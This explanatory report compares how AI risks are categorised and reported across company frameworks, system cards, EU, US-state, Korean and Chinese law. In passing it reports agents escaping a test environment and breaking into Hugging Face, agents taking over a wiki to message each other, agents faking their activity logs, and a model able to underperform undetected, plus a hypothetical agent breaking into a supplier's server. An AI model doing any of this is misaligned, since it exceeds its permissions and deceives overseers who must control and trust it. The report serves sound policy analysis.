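# How AI safety risks are reported: categories, documents, laws and comparisons

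## What an AI safety report is and who writes it

An AI safety report describes harm that an AI system has done or could do, or the steps someone plans to take against that harm. Companies that build AI write most of these reports, and governments, scientific panels and campaigning organisations write the rest. The reports cover harms ranging from biased decisions about individuals to human extinction. Some reports are public, while others go confidentially to a single government office. Much of the reporting concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A recent release by one of them shows how the different documents relate to each other.

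### The documents around one release

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability it labels Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

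The label comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has existed since 2023, long before Astra. It is a safety framework, a developer's standing account of how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. OpenAI published it voluntarily, but Californian law now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union (EU) expects one too. OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework in California and as the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes this newer framework as building on the older one.

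The release itself came with a model report, which covers one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies usually call theirs a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on users under 18, prompts that trick the model into dropping its refusals, and the company's internal use of Astra. OpenAI has kept editing the card. On 22 September, it replaced Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. Customers, researchers, journalists and rival companies can all read the card. It is partly voluntary. California requires developers to publish some report on a new frontier model, but the California Assembly analysis of the bill found that it set no particular standard for the contents, so most of the detail in Astra's card is OpenAI's choice.

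Filings to regulators are less visible. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They can do so through a confidential portal, according to the office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In Europe, developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025). Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed, but the AI Act behind the code is binding on everyone. The public may see very little of these reports, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the code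 for this. Signatories need to publish a summary only when a model could pose more risk than those already on the market, and then only as far as the risk makes it necessary.

The developer may also have to write an incident report, which notifies an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Two cases from the months before Astra's release show how uneven this duty is. In July, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A Californian official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report (Mission Local, 2026), so OpenAI's public account of it was voluntary. OpenAI did file a report with the European Commission in the other case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the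 spring and used it to pass messages to one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the report had arrived but declined to say when OpenAI sent it.

Outsiders also grade the companies, without needing their permission, in scorecards that rate several companies on the same indicators. One example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a public report in which experts give companies letter grades. The institute grades companies even if they decline to answer its survey. The summer edition appeared in July, two months before Astra. OpenAI got a C overall and Anthropic, in first place, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The highest grade for information sharing was a B+, and the highest for existential safety was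 a D+.

### Promises, findings and events

Any of these documents can contain a promise (what a company will do), a finding (what someone measured) or an event (what happened). People have to check each of these in a different way.

Astra's release includes a promise, findings and an event. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to protect a Critical model even during development, whatever its plans for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this passage. The system card's findings include a test of hidden malicious instructions in web pages and other material that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. The event is the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. In the card's short section on internal use,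 OpenAI moves between the promise and the event within a few sentences, so the reader has to distinguish them.

Whether a company has kept a promise depends a great deal on how the promise is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also pointed to the safety report it had released with the model, which clarified the framework's wording.

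To check a finding, someone has to repeat the test or at least examine its design. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol includes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. An outsider would need those tasks, the flagging system and both models to rerun the simulation. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

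Events leave evidence outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The record can still be unreliable. According to Mission Local's summary, METR later investigated the attack and found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

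### Five recurring concerns

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as fraud or an attack on a power grid. Alignment failure, or misalignment, occurs when a system pursues aims or behaves in ways contrary to what its developers or users intended. OpenAI classified the agents' occupation of the German wiki as alignment failure because nobody had asked them to do it. Loss of control is an extreme form of alignment failure in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. The same ability can raise concerns about both misuse and misalignment. Astra's skill at finding software flaws is useful to a criminal and would also make Astra dangerous if it acted on its own. OpenAI says that it strengthened its protections with both possibilities in mind.

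Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Company documents rarely use the term. None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared lists it as a threat; the closest entries are loss of control, in Naver's and xAI's frameworks, and misalignment, in Google DeepMind's. Companies usually use the term catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm above a stated size. In California, that means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is far below extinction, so a company can report on catastrophic risk at length without addressing existential risk.

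An AI system is biased if it systematically treats some groups of people worse than others or produces worse results for them. For example, a recruitment model is biased if it ranks women below equally qualified men. Reports on severe risks often leave bias out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped bias, which the 2025 edition had covered, and narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues intended this narrower scope to complement other assessments that cover fairness and human rights, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. Among the company frameworks, Cohere's and NVIDIA's mention unlawful discrimination.

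International collaboration is an activity rather than a risk, so it belongs on the list for a different reason. Organisations report on it. OpenAI, for example, describes its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It is also a way of producing reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

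### From model cards to legal duties

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Bias was therefore one of its main concerns. Severe risks became more prominent in 2023. That September, companies began to publish safety frameworks. In October, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later built a reporting process. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

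The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them then, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework and found conditions for halting development in only eight of them.

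Binding duties followed. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines under them until August 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

### Two difficulties

AI safety reports from different companies cover different categories of risk. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere's deals with risks such as malware and child sexual exploitation. Companies also define the same risk level differently. OpenAI rates a model High if it enables a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. Microsoft rates a model High if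 it gives comparable help to a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a scientific education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a "low-skilled" person. It is unclear from the definitions whether OpenAI's novice is low-skilled or medium-skilled, and therefore whether the two scales agree. Reports from the same company may not be comparable over time either. In Astra's card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests, the graders and the policies behind them change.

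The other difficulty is that the companies being assessed write most of the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes a practical case for this, pointing out that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It defends California's approach, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and government bodies gain the means to verify it.

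Companies do publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessor's did, and that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform without detection. These findings affect how far anyone can trust the company's other test results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was initially sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports but changed his mind after reading the 186-page report of August 2026, in which he found alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to release. His approval depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst information.

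Readers cannot easily test that condition, because the company also decides what outsiders get to see. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let them see only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A company also cannot report what it has not noticed, and it was outside researchers who found the agents on the German wiki. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would assign part of this work to outsiders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to run mandatory tests, and independent evaluators to work inside the companies with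 access like an employee's.

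## How the risks are divided into categories

Anyone who reports on AI risks needs a list of what to look for, and the choice of list affects what gets reported. If the list omits bias, a company can check every item and never test for bias. Governments and researchers have drawn up dozens of these lists. Some sort risks by cause, such as a criminal's intentions or a fault in the system. Others sort them by the kind of harm, or leave out any harm below a certain size.

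### Sorting by cause

In the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, Bengio and colleagues sort risks mainly by cause, into three categories:

- Malicious use, in which a person sets out to do harm. This includes fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, as well as manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions, in which the system itself goes wrong. These range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control.
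- Systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society. The report covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

Sorting risks by cause helps in choosing a remedy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may stop a would-be poisoner, but it does nothing about an agent that misbehaves while carrying out an innocent request. However, sorting by cause can put similar harms in different categories. Cyberattacks come under malicious use, for example, so an attack that no person wanted has no obvious category.

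The term "systemic risk" can also mislead readers comparing reports, because its meaning in EU law differs from its meaning in the international report. In EU law, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues note the difference in a footnote. If a frontier model helped someone carry out a biological attack, that would be a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in the international report.

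*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks by cause in more detail. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing documents and classifies each by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these three criteria also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

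Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the risks in this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 37% or 38% to humans (the paper gives both figures). Intentional and unintentional causes accounted for 35% each. Of the risks, 62% arose after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages describe what people have written about, and a risk that appears in many documents may still be rare or minor. The researchers did not record how likely or severe the risks are.

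### Sorting by harm

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) mostly sorts risks by the harm a model could do. It combines an open-ended search for risks with a fixed list.

To search for systemic risks, a company lists the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The company then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at least as high as those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model.

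The fixed list has four risks, which every signatory must assess whatever its own search turns up:

- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to design or acquire.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
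- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Bias is not one of the four categories. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since it mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. The open-ended search could identify bias as a risk to fundamental rights, and a separate list of model tendencies that could give rise to a systemic risk includes "discriminatory bias". A company could still argue that bias does not qualify as a systemic risk. Much weaker models can also rank women below equally qualified men, so this kind of bias is arguably not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

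California's law on frontier models, by contrast, applies a threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above a stated size. A developer's work on a frontier model has to "materially contribute" either to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. All of this harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

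- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm that the model caused together with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

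The figure of 50 people is a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed, set it at 100. The single-incident rule probably matters more for what companies report. If a model enabled a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, they would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. Discrimination spread over a million job applications would not reach it either. The wording on cyberattacks also has a gap, because a criminal who closely supervises a model throughout an attack is arguably providing the human oversight that takes the attack outside the definition.

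### Broader catalogues

Other lists cover many more kinds of harm. Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks in their repository into seven domains, which they divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on AI
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
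7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

A risk can belong to more than one domain. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists the same counts, 74 documents and 24 subdomains, but numbers the subdomains slightly differently. Fraud is subdomain 4.3 in the paper and 4.2 on the website, so citing subdomains by name is safer.

The source documents each covered only eight subdomains on average. Few covered the welfare of AI systems (3%) or risks from several AI systems interacting (7%). The catalogue excludes documents that were not in English, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outside users would classify the same risk the same way.

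The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a shorter catalogue, its *Generative AI Profile*, as voluntary guidance in July 2024. Its twelve categories include harmful bias, data privacy, environmental impacts, information security and access to CBRN information, but not loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems.

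China's AI Safety Governance Framework is also non-binding. Version 2.0, from September 2025, divides risks into three classes, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms. Application risks arise when people use it. Derivative risks are the wider effects of large-scale adoption, such as job losses, pressure on energy supplies and amplified bias. The framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what it is for and how widely people use it.

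Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the framework. They include misuse of AI for CBRN weapons and loss of human control, for which the framework suggests circuit breakers and one-click control in extreme situations. China Daily reported that the framework does not rule out AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free of human control. However, listing a risk does not make it a priority. The main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer expect it to remain so.

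ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities released version 3.0, with an updated classification of risks, on 14 September 2026. The new version gives AI agents and robots their own entries among the application risks, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary. It also treats supply chains cut off by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk. An American or European list would be unlikely to include this risk, since the United States imposes many of these controls.

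### Where four concerns appear

The table shows where each list places existential risk, misuse, bias and alignment failure. For China it uses version 2.0.

| List | Existential risk | Misuse | Bias | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No category; closest is loss of control | Malicious use | Outside its scope | Malfunctions, especially loss of control |
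| EU code of practice | No category; closest is loss of control | CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | Not one of the four fixed risks; enters through fundamental rights and as a model tendency | Loss of control; misalignment is also listed as a source of risk |
| California's SB 53 | No category; falls within catastrophic risk | Mainly expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Absent | Unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes; evading control |
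| NIST profile | Absent | Spread over several categories, such as CBRN information and information security | Harmful bias | No category |
| MIT repository | No subdomain; closest are mass harm and AI pursuing its own goals | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| China's Framework 2.0 | No class; closest are CBRN weapons and loss of human control | Includes CBRN weapons and "malicious models" trained by criminals | Derivative risks | Loss of human control |

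None of the six lists has a category called existential risk. One reason is that extinction could have several causes, so a list that sorts by cause splits existential risk between categories. An engineered pandemic would come under misuse or CBRN, while a system that escaped human control would come under malfunctions or loss of control.

Lists that include severity can also obscure it. California's threshold puts human extinction in the same category as an incident that seriously injures 51 people. The EU code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as one of several features companies consider when identifying systemic risks. Neither document calls for a separate estimate of extinction risk.

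Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that Framework 2.0 had brought existential risks into Chinese policy, according to Sheehan and Singer. His examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI behaviour that evolves beyond control.

The catalogues from MIT and NIST and China's framework clearly include bias. The three lists that concentrate on frontier models cover it marginally or not at all, largely because of their purpose. The law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that SB 53 targets catastrophic risk rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

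### One break-in, several labels

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to check its accounts against a supplier's. One invoice is missing, so the agent finds a flaw in the supplier's server, breaks in and copies the invoice. Nobody asked it to, and the company can still switch it off. Is this misuse, a malfunction, a cyber risk or loss of control?

Under the categories in the international report by Bengio and colleagues, the break-in would have to be a reliability problem, which is a type of malfunction. It is not malicious use, the category that covers cyberattacks, because the person who set the task had no harmful purpose. Nor is it loss of control, which the report reserves for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. "Reliability" is an odd label here because the agent was, if anything, too resourceful, but the report does warn in this category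 that people have less chance to intervene when agents act autonomously.

A company that follows the EU code would have to consider the break-in under two of the four fixed risks. The incident is evidence that the model has skills relevant to cyber offence, although breaking into one server is not a large-scale attack. It is also evidence about loss of control, because the company failed to direct the agent reliably. An even better description is "lawlessness", from the code's list of model tendencies. Samwald and colleagues define it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have in a similar position, or to the legally protected interests of those affected.

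The agent's conduct could match two items in California's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the user's control, but the harm is far too small to qualify. The same kind of conduct would pass the harm threshold if the agent had shut down a hospital network and more than 50 patients had died. This threshold is also why the attack on Hugging Face, though a serious intrusion, could fall short of requiring a report in California.

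In the MIT repository, the break-in would get several labels for cause and domain. The cause would be an AI system, and the timing would be post-deployment. Intent is harder to label because the agent broke in as a step towards its goal, which fits the definition of an intentional cause, but its developer and user did not expect this. The break-in fits the domain labels for both AI pursuing its own goals and AI possessing dangerous capabilities. If the agent had done the same during testing, as in the Hugging Face case, the timing would be pre-deployment.

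NIST's profile has no category for the agent's motive, so this case fits most naturally under information security, which describes the effect. China's version 3.0 has an entry for agents. OhmyNews describes controls that closely fit this case. Each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk actions.

The break-in is best described as a cyberattack caused by an alignment failure. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on the definition. The international report has the strictest one, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the EU code, the test is whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. California's wording, evading the control of a developer or user, could cover an agent that escapes its restrictions for an hour. Two companies could therefore have identical incidents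 and report different numbers of losses of control. Recording cause and effect separately would avoid much of this confusion.

### Fixed lists and open-ended searches

The main argument for a fixed list is that it makes reports comparable. If every company has to assess cyber offence, a regulator can compare the assessments and notice when one is missing or thin. Companies that choose their own categories can leave out an inconvenient one, and readers may not notice. METR's comparison shows that existing safety frameworks differ widely in what they cover. Slattery and colleagues add that people use the same word for different risks. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

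A broad fixed list of risks can also expose gaps in a finished document. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) maps every risk that OpenAI's framework prioritised for evaluation onto MIT's 24 subdomains. The empty subdomains are the ones that OpenAI did not prioritise. An empty subdomain is not necessarily a failing, since a company may have good reasons to concentrate on the most severe risks or may report on the others elsewhere.

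Reports that cover the same category may not have comparable results either. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a paper on AI auditing, argues that the MIT repository works as a map of risks but does not show how to measure any of them. Two companies could both report on unequal performance across groups but use unrelated tests. The paper points to AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests built from another list of risks, as a step towards solving this. But AIR-Bench tests models on their own, while an audit has to examine the whole system in the setting where people use it.

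Fixed lists also go out of date. China's framework has had three versions in three years. Version 2.0 covered CBRN misuse and jobs in more depth than the first version, and version 3.0 gave agents a separate entry. Voluntary guidance is fairly easy to revise, but a list in a statute stays the same until legislators amend it. A new kind of AI disaster that matches none of the three items in SB 53 is not a catastrophic risk under that law, even if it could kill many people.

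An open-ended search can pick up new risks sooner. Under the EU code, companies must consider serious incidents, near misses, and information from the AI Office and other bodies. If several agents cooperated in an attack, for instance, a company could add risks from interacting agents to its list without waiting for anyone to revise the code. But the company runs the search and decides which results count as systemic. It has an incentive to find few, because it must analyse every systemic risk it identifies and develop scenarios for how the harm could occur.

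The EU's combination is therefore better than either method alone, because companies cannot dismiss the four fixed risks and must also search for others. How well this works depends on whether the AI Office notices when a company's search was superficial.

### Present harms and extreme risks in one report

People also disagree about whether a report on extinction or mass casualties should cover bias, privacy and other harms that are already widespread. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the international report in 2026, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high. Governments must decide whether to act before the evidence is conclusive, and may act too early or too late.

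Separate reports are also more practical, because bias and bioweapons call for different experts and different evidence. A researcher can measure bias by comparing a system's decisions about different groups. Bengio and colleagues have to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities. A single report on all 24 of MIT's subdomains would probably be very long or very shallow. It would also need to rank the risks, or readers might give a rare but devastating outcome the same weight as a common, minor one.

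One argument for a combined report is that the risks overlap. A recruitment model that ranks women lower when its developer wanted equal treatment is both biased and misaligned. The EU code lists both discriminatory bias and misalignment among model tendencies. Slattery and colleagues note that one AI system may raise concerns about discrimination, competition between developers and existential risk at once. Specialists who read only the report on their own field could miss these connections.

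The line is also hard to draw consistently. The 2026 edition of the international report still covers fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, which are well-documented present harms, as well as early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations. The narrower scope therefore covers harms that the authors consider tied to the frontier of AI, whether present or future, and leaves the rest to others. The reason for including faked intimate images but not bias is debatable.

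Separate reports are reasonable for most purposes, as long as each one states what it leaves out and someone else covers it. Bengio and colleagues list the subjects they dropped and leave them to other bodies, such as the United Nations panel. Company reports have no such arrangement. A developer in California can comply with SB 53 without testing for bias, so what the public learns about bias in its models depends on other laws and on what the company chooses to publish.

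## Which laws require reports, and from whom

No law requires every AI company to report on risk. In the EU, South Korea and three American states, the heaviest duties depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The American states also set a revenue threshold. China's rules depend on the kind of service and who can use it.

| Law | Covers | What companies owe | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
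|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation; above the threshold, also risk assessments and incident reports | AI Office | A summary of the training content | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, model report, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | The public; Cal OES | Framework and model report, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
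| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois' SB 315 (from January 2027, partly 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | The public; the state's emergency agency and Attorney General | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York |
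| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions | Results of risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | No duty to publish these results | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | A list of registered services; labels on AI content | Varies with the law broken; can include suspension |

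### The EU's two sets of duties

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The Article 55 duties apply even if the model has an open licence, and regardless of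 the provider's revenue.

For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company may therefore have full duties for its newest model and still have time to prepare for an older one.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Companies can sign only part of the code. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign any of the code. A company that has not signed a chapter must show in another way that it meets the legal duties that chapter covers.

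Signing also affects what the AI Office receives without asking. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must send the office their complete, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, but they keep the technical documentation themselves and provide it on request.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates these requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

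Accounts also differ on which companies received which requests. Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. If Mondaq is right, the figure of 30 mostly reflects a copyright problem rather than the extent of the EU's safety checks. A company that answers inadequately may face a fine, or the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of the company's model.

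On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders that month to back full enforcement.

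### Three American states with nearly the same law

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the model report and file summaries of the risks from internal use. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million therefore has to report a critical incident, but neither law sets a fine for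 failing to do so.

New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's law, but some differences remain, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The largest is that New York requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The company must renew this statement, which names its contacts and main owners, at least every two years. Registered companies also share the cost of running the office that supervises them.

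That office, known as DIGIT, has opened an online portal, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A company that fails to file or to correct false information may have to pay $1,000 a day. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a state spokesperson would not explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law.

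New York's office also has more control over the confidential filings. Developers need its approval to submit summaries of internal risk on any schedule other than quarterly, which Cal OES does not require. Under the office's current guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

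Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. Incident reporting and registration begin in January 2027, and safety frameworks and audits become compulsory in January 2028. The Act also requires large developers to publish the risk summaries in their model reports in a machine-readable format. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, says only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

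All three states exempt the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from public-records laws, so the public has no right to see them. Officials will instead produce annual reports that combine information about incidents anonymously, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may be vague, because so few companies train models this large that even a short description could identify the company.

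The fines are small relative to the size of the companies most likely to pay them. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The state penalties reach further in one respect, because a large developer in California or New York can be liable for breaking its own safety framework. The Attorney General can therefore sue over a promise that began as voluntary.

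### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties apply only to systems that meet the implementing decree's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks with a broad, serious effect on people's lives, safety or rights.

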